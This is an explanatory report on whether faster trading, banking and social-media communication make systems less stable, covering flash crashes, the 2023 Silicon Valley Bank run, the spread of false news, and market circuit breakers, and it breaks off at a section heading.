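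Trading costs fell when Tokyo's exchange sped up but rose when Taiwan's did. A model by Albert Menkveld and Marius Zoican, which Indriawan and colleagues describe, offers one explanation. On a faster exchange, market makers can update their prices sooner, but they also more often encounter traders looking to exploit outdated quotes. In the model, costs fall if news is frequent compared with the arrival of ordinary investors, and rise if it is rare. The exchanges also differed before the changes. Tokyo already handled orders one at a time, so Arrowhead shortened an existing race between market makers and fast traders, while Taiwan's switch to that method created a new one.

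### Crashes are too rare for short studies

Most of these studies compare a few months before a change with a few months after it, which is long enough to measure trading costs and ordinary volatility but not crash risk. Suppose a market has a flash crash once every five years on average. The chance of at least one in a given three months is about 5%. If a new trading system doubled the risk, that chance would rise to about 10%. In both cases, the three months would most likely contain no crash, so the study could not show whether the system had raised the risk.

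Larger samples don't necessarily solve this problem. Conrad and colleagues also examined 4.4 million occasions in 2010 and 2011 when American traders bought or sold at least 10,000 shares in quick succession. Trading costs were about the same in the five minutes before and after, so the market usually absorbed sudden large orders well. But an average over 4.4 million cases would hardly change if a handful had ended in disaster.

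Later flash crashes had various triggers. On 15 October 2014, the yield on ten-year US government bonds dropped sharply and rebounded within about 12 minutes, without obvious news. Kirilenko and colleagues suggested that such events might be part of a "new normal". In October 2016, the pound lost about 9% against the dollar within minutes and soon recovered much of the loss. This happened early in the Asian trading day, when few people were trading.

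In May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London who wanted to sell $58 million of shares created an order for $444 billion by mistake. The bank's controls blocked part of it, but an algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the rest, and Swedish share prices briefly fell by as much as 8%. An enormous order started this crash, so it is weak evidence that speed by itself is dangerous. But the algorithm was meant to spread the sale over the day, and a faster one would have sold more before the trader noticed.

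In a clear recent example, false news moved the American stock market before it was corrected. On 7 April 2025, shares were falling because of new tariffs when a false report spread online that President Trump was considering pausing the tariffs for 90 days. Within minutes, the S&P 500 went from a loss to a gain of more than 3%. It dropped again when the White House denied the report, less than an hour after it first spread, and anyone who had bought near the top lost money.

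## Bank runs before and after online banking

Banks promise to repay deposits at any time but lend most of the money out for years. In 1983, the economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig showed that fear of a run can therefore cause one, even at a bank that could otherwise repay everybody.

### How a run can cause itself

*Bank Failures* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2026) uses a simple version of this idea. Suppose a bank owes its depositors $90 million. It has $20 million in cash and has lent $80 million, which borrowers will repay next year. If the depositors wait, the bank will have $100 million and can pay them all. If they all ask for their money today, the bank pays out its $20 million and closes. An official receiver then collects the loans, but may recover only 80% of their value because it knows the borrowers less well than the bank did. That leaves $64 million for the remaining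 $70 million of deposits, or about 91 cents per dollar.

Waiting is safe if the others wait, but if they run, the first in the queue get a full dollar and the rest get 91 cents. A depositor who expects a run should therefore join it. The outcome also depends on how much the loans are worth:

| Value of the loans if the bank keeps them | Bank's assets if everyone waits | Payment per dollar to latecomers in a run | Result |
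|---|---|---|---|
| $64 million | $84 million | 73 cents | The bank fails with or without a run |
| $80 million | $100 million | 91 cents | The bank fails only if depositors run |
| $88 million | $108 million | $1 | Nobody has a reason to run |

A run can be the real cause of failure only in the middle case, when the loans are worth between $70 million and $87.5 million.

The model does not include time, but speed can matter in two of its extensions. In one, the bank can borrow against its loans. If lenders will advance 90% of the loans' value, the bank can raise $72 million, pay everyone and survive. But borrowing takes time to arrange, and if the cash runs out first, the bank closes anyway. In the other, some depositors are "sleepy" and never react. If they hold $70 million of the $90 million in deposits, the remaining depositors cannot use up the bank's cash. Faster communication might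 prompt sleepy depositors to react, which would make the run larger as well as quicker.

### The run on Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank's deposits tripled from about $62 billion at the end of 2019 to $189 billion two years later, as investors invested heavily in start-ups. The bank put much of this money into long-term bonds. When interest rates rose in 2022, those bonds lost value because new ones paid more. By the end of the year, the bonds it planned to hold to maturity were worth about $15 billion less than its accounts showed, which was nearly as much as its equity of about $16 billion.

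On the evening of Wednesday 8 March 2023, the bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of other bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise $2.25 billion from investors. On Thursday, customers withdrew $42 billion, which is more than $1 million a second over a ten-hour day. The bank expected to lose another $100 billion on Friday, but California's regulator closed it that morning.

The bank's weaknesses had been public for weeks. On 18 January, an account called Raging Capital Ventures described the bank's bond losses, uninsured deposits and dependence on venture capital in a series of tweets. *Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst*, by Anthony Cookson and colleagues, reports that the first of these tweets attracted modest interest in January but more than 1,000 retweets once the run had begun. This suggests that depositors needed both fast access to the facts and a reason to think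 others would act on them. Wednesday's announcement may have provided that reason.

### Comparison with 1984 and 2008

Jonathan Rose, a Federal Reserve historian, wrote the St. Louis Fed comparison of recent and earlier runs. It includes Washington Mutual, a large savings bank that failed in 2008, and Silvergate and Signature, two banks that served many cryptocurrency firms.

| Bank | Start of run | Deposits covered by insurance | Share withdrawn | Duration |
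|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continental Illinois | May 1984 | 15% | 30% | 7 business days |
| Washington Mutual | September 2008 | 74% | 10.1% | 12 business days |
| Silvergate | Late 2022 | 11% | 52% | Possibly 7 days or less |
| Silicon Valley Bank | 9 March 2023 | 6% | 25%, with 62% more due the next day | 1 day before closure |
| Signature | 10 March 2023 | 10% | 20%, with 9% more due the next business day | 1 day before closure |
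| First Republic | 10 March 2023 | 32% | 57% | 5 to 10 business days |

Rose argues that the technology for moving money explains little of the difference in speed, since large companies could already transfer money electronically in 1984. Continental's lobby stayed calm while its wire room received a large number of withdrawal orders. By the 1970s, even cheques cleared in a little under two days on average. If modern technology had saved every Continental depositor two days, the run would still have taken about five business days.

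The size of the largest accounts doesn't explain the difference either, since the ten largest creditors supplied 9% of Continental's funds and the ten largest depositors held 8% of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits. But Continental's large customers came from many industries, while Silicon Valley Bank's were mostly technology and life-science companies with investors in common. Signature's and Silvergate's cryptocurrency customers paid each other instantly on the banks' own networks, so they were used to moving money fast. A Silvergate customer could also notice when its trading partners stopped using the network.

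Washington Mutual's run was slow and small by comparison, as one would expect of a bank with three quarters of its deposits insured. But seven severe runs, including one at Wachovia in 2008, are too few to separate the effects of insurance, similarity and technology. Rose's estimate of a day or two at most also covers only how fast money could move, not how fast depositors could warn each other. Silicon Valley Bank's depositors coordinated partly through smartphones and social media, so their connections depended partly on new technology.

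### Did Twitter make the runs worse?

Cookson and colleagues collected 5.4 million tweets from January 2020 to 13 March 2023 that mentioned a bank's stock-market symbol. They ranked banks by the number of tweets about them between 1 January and 15 February 2023, before the run. The median bank in the top third had 344 tweets a month, and the median bank in the bottom third had about 22.

In the June 2023 draft, banks in the top third for Twitter exposure lost 6.6 percentage points more of their stock market value between 1 and 14 March than banks in the bottom third. The revised estimate is 4.3 points. For comparison, a one-standard-deviation increase in the share of uninsured deposits was associated with a loss of 4.1 points in the draft. Twitter exposure mattered most at banks that had both large bond losses and many uninsured deposits.

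People might simply have tweeted more about weak banks. Cookson and colleagues tested this in several ways:

- They measured exposure in October and November 2022, and again in late November and December, and got similar results.
- They checked whether users had gone back to the earlier tweets. Even among tweets that somebody had shared, users shared fewer than 5% of those from before the run again during it.
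- They compared banks hour by hour. During the run, more tweets in the previous four hours predicted a larger fall in the share prices of risky banks, even after adjustment for recent price changes.

These checks make it unlikely that the tweets merely reflected weakness that everyone could already see. But Twitter attention was not random across banks. A bank with many technology customers probably attracts more tweets and has depositors who talk to each other privately. Cookson and Schiller (2023) noted that Silicon Valley Bank's customers reportedly also used phone calls, group texts, Slack and WhatsApp, for which no public data exist. If private communication drove most of the withdrawals, a bank's Twitter exposure may partly reflect how connected its depositors were, which would fit Rose's explanation.

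The main outcome measured is also share prices, not withdrawals. Uninsured deposits did fall more at risky banks with high Twitter exposure, but banks publish deposit figures only quarterly, so the figures don't show whether the money left before or after the tweets.

### Twitter in quieter times

Twitter may also affect deposits outside a crisis. *Risky Tweets in Quiet Times* (Gam, Liu and Xu, 2026) studied deposits at American banks from 2009 to 2022. Non-core deposits, such as large uninsured time deposits, are more likely to be withdrawn when a bank does badly. When return on equity fell by ten percentage points, the most tweeted-about third of banks lost more of these deposits over two quarters than the least tweeted-about third. The extra loss was about 1% of assets, or 0.6% after adjusting for factors that affected all banks in a given quarter. Core deposits showed no such effect.

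Gam and colleagues found similar results at banks whose finances were easy to judge from their accounts. They concluded that Twitter both spreads information and makes depositors worry about what others will do. Volunteers in laboratory bank runs reacted to each other's withdrawals in much the same way.

Gam and colleagues used a change at Twitter, which doubled the maximum length of a tweet in November 2017, as a natural experiment. Banks that had received little attention then got about 38% more tweets, relative to other banks, and their non-core deposits became more than twice as sensitive to poor results. This increase in sensitivity is more than ten times what the paper's comparison across banks would predict from 38% more tweets, so the estimate may be imprecise or something else may have changed at those banks. The result is also evidence about attention more than speed, because the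 change allowed longer tweets but didn't make them faster.

### Digital banks and payment records

Customers of a digital bank can move money without visiting a branch, which might make its deposits less stable. Efraim Benmelech, Jun Yang and Michal Zator found that banks that had few branches for their size and spent heavily on information technology lost more deposits in early 2023. Naz Koont, João Santos and Luigi Zingales found that deposits also leave digital banks faster when interest rates rise. That could weaken a bank before any panic, because it must either pay depositors more or replace the deposits it loses.

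Payment records show the withdrawals more directly. In *Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time*, Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner (2024) examined 663 active banks using confidential records from Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large payments. They counted a run when a bank's net outflow on any day between 9 and 14 March 2023 was more than five standard deviations above normal. Twenty-two banks met this test, and some lost 10% of their assets in a single day.

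The amount of money leaving these banks rose much more than the number of payments, so a few large depositors must have withdrawn most of the money. Payments through the separate system that households mostly use were almost normal on the run days. This is strong evidence that ordinary people with banking apps did not drive the runs of 2023. However, Cipriani and colleagues could not rule out that households would have followed if the government had not stepped in that weekend. Digital banks may have lost more deposits because they also had more large business customers.

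The records also support part of the case for social contagion. Banks with weak finances were more likely to suffer a run, but many banks with even weaker finances did not. Having publicly traded shares was a strong predictor, perhaps because depositors can all see a falling share price at once and infer that others are worried. But of the 30 banks whose shares fell by more than 20%, only nine suffered a run. This weakens conclusions about depositors drawn from share prices, including those in Cookson and colleagues' main test.

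### Response time and the weekend

On the Thursday of the run, Silicon Valley Bank had to turn bonds into cash within hours. Banks can borrow from the Federal Reserve's *discount window* if they pledge assets as security, but at the end of 2022 the bank had pledged only $5.3 billion. That amount would have covered about 75 minutes of withdrawals at Thursday's pace. To borrow more, the bank had to move bonds held at other institutions, a process it had not tested in 2022.

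Fedwire closed at 7 p.m. Eastern time on Fridays and did not reopen until Sunday evening. This limited emergency lending, but it also stopped large withdrawals, so the weekend worked rather like a trading halt. Regulators usually close a failing bank on a Friday evening, which gives them two days to find a buyer. They had to close Silicon Valley Bank on a Friday morning, before they had found one.

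The government used the weekend to prepare its response, and on Sunday 12 March it guaranteed all deposits at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature. The Federal Reserve also announced a new lending programme that day. Cipriani and colleagues found that 19 banks still suffered runs on Monday. The money left throughout the day, so customers had not simply queued these withdrawals over the weekend. The guarantee formally covered only the two failed banks, so large depositors elsewhere still had a reason to withdraw their money. The outflows stopped on Tuesday, according to Liberty Street Economics (2024), the New York Fed's research blog.

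Most of the 22 banks survived because they could borrow cash as fast as depositors withdrew it. All of them borrowed from the Federal Home Loan Banks, which lend to their member banks, and some also borrowed heavily from the Federal Reserve. They did not sell their bonds at a loss. By the end of June, the average surviving bank had recovered its lost deposits relative to other banks, though it had to pay higher interest. The June 2026 revision by Cipriani and colleagues adds that these banks eventually replaced uninsured deposits with insured ones.

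### Would a slower run have saved the bank?

With more time, Silicon Valley Bank could have borrowed against its bonds, but the bonds would still have earned less than the interest on the loans. The bank planned to hold about $91 billion of them to maturity, and they earned about 1.7% a year. If it had replaced the deposits that funded them by borrowing at 4.5%, it would have lost about $2.5 billion a year, or about $15 billion over the roughly six years that the bonds had left on average. That total is close to the loss that its accounts did not show.

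Silicon Valley Bank might have survived if its depositors had stayed and accepted low interest, because holding its bonds would then have cost much less. Cookson and colleagues estimated that its assets had lost about 12% of their value, close to the median for the banks they studied. Many banks with similar losses are still open. The bank's solvency thus depended partly on whether its depositors would stay, which makes it hard to separate the run from the weakness that provoked it.

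In slower runs elsewhere, the extra time mostly helped depositors rather than shareholders. Continental's regulators used the ten days of its run to assemble a rescue, and on 17 May 1984 they guaranteed all of its depositors and general creditors. The government later took control of the bank, and its shareholders lost almost everything. In 2008, regulators had time to arrange Washington Mutual's sale to JPMorgan Chase, so its depositors lost nothing, but its shareholders and many of its bondholders lost money. First Republic received $30 billion in deposits from eleven large banks in March 2023 but failed on 1 May.

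The longer history also suggests that most failed banks were beyond saving. Correia and colleagues reviewed evidence from more than 5,000 American bank failures since 1863. Before federal deposit insurance began in the 1930s, a quarter of failing banks lost more than 20% of their deposits just before they closed. But banks that failed with a run had been declining for years, much like those that failed without one, and the assets of failed banks covered only 75% of their debts on average. Correia and colleagues estimated that runs on solvent banks accounted for 8% of failures if closing a bank destroys none of its value, and 22% if it destroys a fifth of it.

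*Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure* (2026) also found that runs may make weak banks fail sooner, while the banks that survive runs tend to be healthy. Large runs have become uncommon among failing banks. According to *Failing Banks* (2025), deposit outflows of more than 20% preceded only 3% of failures between 1993 and 2024.

Fast runs may be more dangerous than this history suggests. Correia and colleagues explain that solvent banks often survived runs because they borrowed from other banks, raised capital from investors, or temporarily stopped paying out cash. Loans and new capital take time to arrange. If a bank can lose a quarter of its deposits in a day, this help may now arrive too late, even for a solvent bank.

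A slower run at Silicon Valley Bank might also have protected other banks. On 10 March, outflows from those banks were concentrated in the hours after regulators announced that Silicon Valley Bank had failed. If the bank had lasted until that evening, regulators might have sold it over the weekend and announced the failure and the buyer together. That might have prevented some of the other runs, even if Silicon Valley Bank's shareholders had still lost everything.

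### What supervisors concluded

In its April 2023 review of the failure, the Federal Reserve blamed the bank's managers for neglecting basic risks and its own supervisors for acting too slowly. It also concluded that social media, closely connected depositors and new technology might have permanently changed the speed of bank runs. In July, without imposing a new requirement, American regulators advised banks to keep several sources of emergency cash, including the discount window, and to test them regularly. In May 2024, Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, said the Fed was considering a rule that would make larger banks keep enough reserves and pledged assets to cover part of their uninsured deposits.

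For most uninsured deposits from non-financial companies, the main international rule on bank liquidity assumes that 40% or less will leave during a 30-day crisis. Silicon Valley Bank, which was exempt from the American version, lost a quarter of its deposits in one day. Rose argues that the right change to the rule depends on why the runs were so fast. If the main cause was technology, regulators should assume larger outflows of uninsured deposits at every bank. If the main cause was that depositors were similar and connected, regulators should find out which banks have such depositors and tailor those banks' requirements. The payment records favour the second approach, because only 22 of the 663 banks suffered runs although all had access to the same payment system.

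Correia and colleagues argued in 2026 that emergency lending is not enough and policy also has to keep banks solvent. More capital makes a bank less likely to fail from its losses and gives depositors less reason to run.

Longer hours for payment systems have a less certain effect. In July 2023, the Federal Reserve launched FedNow, which lets customers of participating banks send money at any time, including weekends. In 2024, it proposed opening Fedwire every day of the year. Opening every day could let a bank receive emergency funds on a Saturday, but large depositors could also withdraw then, and regulators would lose the two quiet days they have relied on to find a buyer for a failing bank.

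## How fast and how far posts spread on social media

Social media platforms record the time of every post and repost, so researchers can follow one message through thousands or even millions of people. Nobody has a similarly full record of who warned whom during the run on Silicon Valley Bank.

### How researchers measure a cascade

Suppose Ana posts a rumour at noon. Ben, Chloe and Dan repost it from Ana at 12:05, 12:10 and 12:30. Eva reposts it from Ben at 12:35, and Femi and Gus repost it from Eva at 1:00 and 2:00. The table describes this cascade and one in which all six people repost from Ana at these same times.

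| Measure | Meaning | Ana's cascade | If everyone reposted from Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | People who posted or reposted | 7 | 7 |
| Depth | Steps in the longest chain | 3 | 1 |
| Maximum breadth | Most people at the same number of steps from Ana | 3 | 6 |
| Structural virality | Average number of steps between two members | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Speed | Time until four people have posted | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |

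Researchers usually receive data like those in the last column. Twitter, Bluesky and similar platforms typically attribute every repost to the original author (DeVerna, Pierri and colleagues, 2024, *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics*). Researchers then have to guess who reposted from whom, for example by assuming that people repost from accounts they follow.

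DeVerna and colleagues tested how much these guesses matter by reconstructing 28,062 Twitter cascades under different assumptions. For cascades of more than about 100 people, any two versions of the same cascade had fewer than a fifth of their links in common. Size and speed don't depend on these guesses, so they are more reliable measures than depth or breadth.

Most cascades are tiny. *Online propagation of emotions*, published in December 2025, examined 91,868 cascades of posts about celebrity suicides. Two thirds consisted of one post and one repost.

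### True and false news on Twitter

The best-known study of online cascades is *The spread of true and false news online* (2018), by Vosoughi, Roy and Aral. It covers about 126,000 cascades on Twitter from 2006 to 2017, involving some 3 million people. Six fact-checking organisations had judged the stories true, false or mixed.

True stories rarely spread to more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false cascades routinely reached between 1,000 and 100,000. True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people, and about 20 times as long to reach a depth of ten reshares.

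People who spread false stories on Twitter had fewer followers and were less active than those who spread true ones. After adjustment for such differences, false stories were 70% more likely to be retweeted. They also contained more new information, relative to what users had seen in the previous 60 days, and drew more replies expressing surprise and disgust. Automated accounts sped up the spread of true and false stories about equally.

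Fact-checkers may choose unusual rumours, so Vosoughi and colleagues had three students judge another 13,240 cascades that no fact-checker had examined. The results were nearly identical to those for the fact-checked rumours.

The sixfold difference in speed is hard to interpret because true and false stories also differed in how far they spread. According to Science News, no true story in the data reached more than about 1,600 people. A true story that reached 1,500 was therefore close to its limit, where growth is slow, while many false stories were still growing quickly at that point. Suppose two cascades both double every hour at first and then level off along the same kind of S-shaped curve. One that ends at 1,600 people takes 14.6 hours to reach 1,500, and one that ends at 50,000 takes 10.6 hours. The smaller cascade takes 37% longer even though both started at the same speed, but this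 is far less than the sixfold difference in the data.

### Comparing cascades of the same size

In *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* (2021), Jonas Juul and Johan Ugander reanalysed the Twitter data. When they compared true and false cascades that had reached the same number of people, almost all the differences in shape disappeared.

Size alone can produce such differences. Suppose small cascades always have a depth of 2 and large ones a depth of 8. If 10% of false cascades are large but only 1% of true ones are, the average depth is 2.6 for false stories and 2.1 for true ones, even though false and true cascades of the same size are equally deep.

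The method can detect real differences, since cascades of equal size still differed in shape when Juul and Ugander applied it to videos, pictures, news and petitions. However, researchers had inferred the links in the true and false cascades with the same rule, which may have made those cascades look more alike than they were.

In Stanford News' *The best way to counter fake news is to limit person-to-person spread* (2021), Juul says that false news "spreads person to person at a higher rate". "Rate" here means the chance that someone who sees a story passes it on, not how soon they do so. In the rumour model, a higher chance raises *R*₀ but does not change the shape of cascades that reach a given size.

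Comparing cascades of the same size is the closest researchers have come to separating how fast posts spread from how far. In the slides *What does who-infected-who tell us about contagion?*, Juul also attributes the greater speed of false news to its larger cascades. But a cascade's shape alone doesn't show how quickly it spread. If everyone in Ana's cascade had reposted twice as fast, its size, depth and breadth would be the same.

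Studies that measured the delays directly disagree:

- *Mechanisms of True and False Rumor Sharing in Social Media* (2022) adjusted for cascade size and found that people took about 10% longer to respond to false rumours at the model's baseline age and depth. The difference grew as rumours aged, but shrank further down the chain and could reverse.
- *Network Inference from a Mixture of Diffusion Models for Fake News Mitigation* (2020) also found longer average gaps between posts in false cascades.
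- *A study on information disorders on social networks* (2023) used posts from Chile and found the opposite. False content took two hours to reach a size that true content reached in six.

False news spreads further than true news on Twitter, but it is unclear whether each person passes it on sooner. Comparing cascades of equal size also cannot show whether speed makes them larger. If some rumours grow large because they spread faster than their corrections, comparing them only with other large rumours hides that effect.

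### Slow posts that spread far

Some of the largest cascades on Facebook grew slowly. *Do Diffusion Protocols Govern Cascade Growth?* (Cheng, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2018) studied 98 very large cascades from 2014 to 2016. The slowest type included the Ice Bucket Challenge, in which people filmed themselves pouring iced water over their heads and nominated friends to do the same.

| How people joined | Cascades | Average delay per step | Average number of participants |
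|---|---|---|---|
| Reposting | 34 | 23 seconds | 1.0 million |
| Adding a frame to their profile picture | 56 | 2.6 minutes | 0.9 million |
| Volunteering for a task | 3 | 3.6 hours | 1.0 million |
| Accepting a nomination | 5 | 12.3 hours | 6.1 million |

Each step in the nomination cascades took almost 2,000 times as long as a step in the reposting cascades, but the nomination cascades were about six times as large. Although each nomination went to only a few people, they were much more likely to join because their friends would notice if they didn't.

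In all four types, participants who brought in at least one other person brought in about 1.8 on average. Cheng and colleagues call this a reproduction number, but it differs from *R*₀ because it leaves out everyone who brought in nobody. In Ana's cascade it would be 2, because Ana, Ben and Eva prompted six reposts between them.

These results show that a slow cascade can still spread very far. However, the study included only cascades that had succeeded, so slowing a given post might still reduce its reach. *The logic of cascades*, from the Berlin research institute HIIG, reports that among ordinary Facebook posts, the speed of the first five reshares was the best single predictor of a cascade's eventual size. This correlation doesn't show that speed causes the extra reach, because an appealing post probably attracts both faster and more reshares.

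### Shorter bursts of attention

Public attention also seems to move from topic to topic faster than it used to. *Accelerating dynamics of collective attention* (Lorenz-Spreen, Mønsted and colleagues, 2019) tracked the 50 most used hashtags on Twitter in each hour. On average, a hashtag spent a total of 17.5 hours in this group during 2013 and 11.9 hours during 2016. Hashtags rose and fell more steeply, but their average peak stayed about the same.

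Popular films, Google searches, Reddit discussions and phrases in books also gained and lost attention faster over time, but the pace barely changed for scientific citations and visits to Wikipedia pages.

Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which people produce posts about a topic at a rate *p* and grow bored by consuming them at a rate *c*. For a topic without competitors, the peak is proportional to *p*/*c*, and how long the topic lasts is proportional to 1/*p*. If both rates double, the peak stays the same and the topic lasts half as long. If only production doubles, the topic also lasts half as long, but the peak doubles. The stable peaks on Twitter therefore suggest that production and consumption sped up together.

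The peaks in attention were no higher and ended sooner, which looks more like quicker recovery than lower stability. But people can lose interest in a false story without learning that it is false. A fact-check that takes 14 hours would come out while a topic that lasts 17.5 hours is still popular, but after one that lasts 11.9 hours has faded.

Late corrections are a problem on X (formerly Twitter). *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) studied corrections that users write and rate. It compared each corrected post with a weighted combination of similar uncorrected posts. Reposts fell by nearly half after a note appeared, but by only a little over a tenth over the post's whole life, because most of the reposting happened before the note appeared.

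Quick turnover can also push out important news. ScienceNordic describes how a controversial Danish finance bill received little attention in December 2018 because a dispute over a song had dominated the news since the day before. This is only one example. A researcher on the study warned, in comments published by the Bernstein Network, a German neuroscience organisation, that the data show only that collective attention spans are narrowing. They don't show how well individuals judge what they read.

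### Effects outside social media

*Diffusion Dynamics with Changing Network Composition* (2013) counts cascades of protest messages by checking whether followers posted soon after the people they followed. This describes how the messages spread, but it can't show that they caused anyone to protest, since followers may have reacted to the same news as the people they followed. The most convincing evidence that online posts change events outside a platform comes from differences in who had access to it.

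The economists Ruben Enikolopov, Alexey Makarin and Maria Petrova found a better test in Russia. The founder of the social network VK had studied at St Petersburg State University, and many of its first users were fellow students. Cities that happened to have sent more students there while he was enrolled later had more VK users. During the protests of 2011, a 10% increase in VK users raised the number of protesters by about 19%. VK did not make people more critical of the government, so it probably helped already dissatisfied people coordinate.

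Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz used internet and Facebook outages to study attacks on refugees in Germany. When anti-refugee posts were common, attacks rose more in places with many Facebook users. During outages, this difference largely disappeared. Outages are unlikely to depend on local hostility to refugees, so this is fairly strong evidence that Facebook contributed to the violence.

Both studies measure the effect of access to a platform, so neither isolates the effect of speed. A city without VK lacks the platform's connections as well as its speed, and an outage stops messages instead of delaying them. The Twitter evidence on bank runs has a similar limitation.

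The effects of a post can be timed much more precisely in financial markets. In April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. Vosoughi and colleagues cite an estimate that the false tweet reduced the value of shares by $130 billion. Prices recovered within minutes, once the Associated Press and the White House denied the report. The timing leaves little doubt that the tweet caused the fall, but both the rumour and its correction travelled fast, so it is hard to say whether slower communication would have reduced the damage.

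In 2020, academics working with Meta tested the effect of resharing more directly by removing reshared posts from the feeds of randomly chosen Facebook users for three months. These users saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, but their political opinions did not detectably change. But everyone else still saw reshared posts, so the experiment couldn't test what would happen if information slowed down across the whole network.

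### Recommended posts and missing data

Most of this evidence comes from platforms that have since changed. The hashtag data end in 2016 and Vosoughi and colleagues' data in 2017. Vosoughi and colleagues also assumed, in constructing their cascades, that people retweet only from accounts they follow. DeVerna and colleagues note that about half the posts in X's "For you" feed now come from accounts the user does not follow. A recommendation system can show a post to a million strangers without anyone reposting it, so a cascade of reposts may miss much of a post's audience.

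AI-generated posts may spread differently too. In 2025, Chiara Drolsbach and Nicolas Pröllochs studied misleading posts on X that users had flagged for correction. The AI-generated ones tended to come from smaller accounts but were more likely to go viral than the others. The sample leaves out AI-generated posts that nobody noticed, and the difference could be due to the subjects people choose to generate rather than the use of AI. The finding that automated accounts spread true and false news equally dates from before such accounts could write convincing posts of their own.

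Repeating the older studies has become harder. Twitter ended free access to its data in 2023, and in 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, which researchers used to track public posts on Facebook and Instagram. Since October 2025, the European Union's Digital Services Act has let approved researchers request internal data from the largest platforms, but only to study risks within the EU.

The most important missing data for research on speed are the times when each post appeared on each user's screen. Without them, outside researchers can't tell whether a post spread quickly because people passed it on sooner or because the platform showed it to more people at once.

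## Tests of deliberate delay in markets and messaging

Exchanges and messaging companies sometimes slow their own systems on purpose. Exchanges have halted trading for minutes and held back orders for microseconds, and messaging companies have limited how widely people can forward a message. These rules are more direct tests of whether delay makes a system more stable, although most of them also change something else.

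### Halting a whole market

A *circuit breaker* is a rule that halts activity when something, usually a price, moves by a set amount. American exchanges adopted the first circuit breaker for the whole stock market in 1988, after the crash of October 1987. During a halt, investors can find out what has happened and buyers have time to arrive.

China introduced its own circuit breaker in January 2016. A 5% move in the CSI 300, an index of 300 large Chinese companies, halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. The index fell through both thresholds on two of the first four trading days. On the second of those days, the market was open for only about 13 minutes. Regulators suspended the rule from 8 January.

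The American rule halts trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%. A 20% fall closes the market for the day. The index reached the first threshold four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, but never the second. The Chinese times below come from *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, by Jian, Zhu and colleagues, and the American figures come from the exchanges' *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group* (2021).

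| Date | Start of first halt | Largest fall that day | How the day ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, 4 January 2016 | 1:12 p.m. | About 7% | Market closed at 1:33 p.m. |
| China, 7 January 2016 | 9:42 a.m. | About 7% | Market closed at 9:58 a.m. |
| US, 9 March 2020 | 9:34:13 a.m. | 8.0% | Down 7.6% |
| US, 12 March 2020 | 9:35:44 a.m. | 9.6% | Down 9.5% |
| US, 16 March 2020 | 9:30:01 a.m. | 12.2% | Down 12% |
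| US, 18 March 2020 | 12:56:17 p.m. | 9.8% | Down 5.2% |

Prices fell further after the first halt on all six days. The main difference is the gap between the first and second thresholds, which was two percentage points in China and six in the United States. If the second American threshold had been 9% and prices had moved the same way, they would have reached it on three of the four days in March 2020.

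Something similar had already happened in the United States on 27 October 1997, when a 4.5% fall in the Dow Jones index halted trading for 30 minutes. The index fell to the next threshold 24 minutes after trading resumed, and the market closed early. Many in the industry later thought that having the two thresholds so close together might have added to the selling, and the exchanges moved them much further apart.

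China's circuit breaker was probably not the only cause of the falls in January 2016. A survey had shown Chinese factories contracting, the central bank had let the currency weaken, and a ban on share sales by large shareholders was about to expire, although Jian and colleagues say there was no major economic news that week. Prices also kept falling after regulators removed the circuit breaker, and the CSI 300 lost about 6% on 26 January.

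### How a halt can attract prices

The *magnet effect* is the tendency of prices to move faster towards the threshold for a trading halt as they get close to it. Subrahmanyam (1994), in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*, argued that traders who fear a halt trade earlier than they otherwise would, which can make prices swing more.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) gives a detailed model of how this could happen. Two groups of investors disagree about what a share will be worth, and the optimists borrow money to buy more shares. While the market is open, they can keep their debts manageable by selling a few shares whenever the price falls. During a halt they can't sell, and bad news could leave them unable to repay. They therefore want to clear their debts before a halt begins. To do that they have to sell shares, and the only buyers are the pessimists,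 who won't pay more than they think the shares are worth.

Suppose optimists own 80% of the wealth and value a share at $100, while pessimists own the rest and value it at $90. Without a circuit breaker, the price is roughly the average of the two values weighted by wealth, or $98. If a circuit breaker halts trading at $90, the optimists' selling can push the price down by $8 and trigger the halt. If each group owned half of the wealth, the price without the rule would be $95, so the rule would lower it by only $5. The effect is larger when pessimists own less of the wealth. Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) found this surprising in an earlier draft of their paper.

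The optimists start reducing their debts before the price reaches the threshold. They sell more as the price gets closer, which raises volatility and makes a halt more likely.

In the 2017 draft, a tighter threshold made very large gaps between the day's highest and lowest prices rarer, but it made medium-sized gaps more common and increased volatility within the day. Whether the rule appears to stabilise prices can therefore depend on the measure used. Chen and colleagues also warned that testing a new circuit breaker on prices from a period without one will underestimate how often it will halt trading. China's exchanges had tested their design on prices from 2015, when they had no market-wide circuit breaker.

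The draft concluded that circuit breakers made investors worse off, because in that version of the model people traded to share risk. A pension fund that needs to reduce its risk, for example, can't do so during a halt. In the 2024 version, some trading is irrational speculation, and a halt can protect speculators from their own mistakes. Halts can therefore leave investors as a whole better or worse off, depending on which kind of trading matters more.

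Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024), in *Circuit breakers and market runs*, modelled a panic more like a bank run. Investors worry that they will all need cash tomorrow, so some sell today to get ahead of the others. If nobody ends up needing cash, those sales were wasteful, and a trading halt would have prevented them. But regulators can't tell these sellers from people who need cash now. Halting trading after only a small price fall can also backfire when the risk of needing cash tomorrow is low. It limits how much investors can lose by selling early, so more of them do it.

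### Evidence from China and the United States

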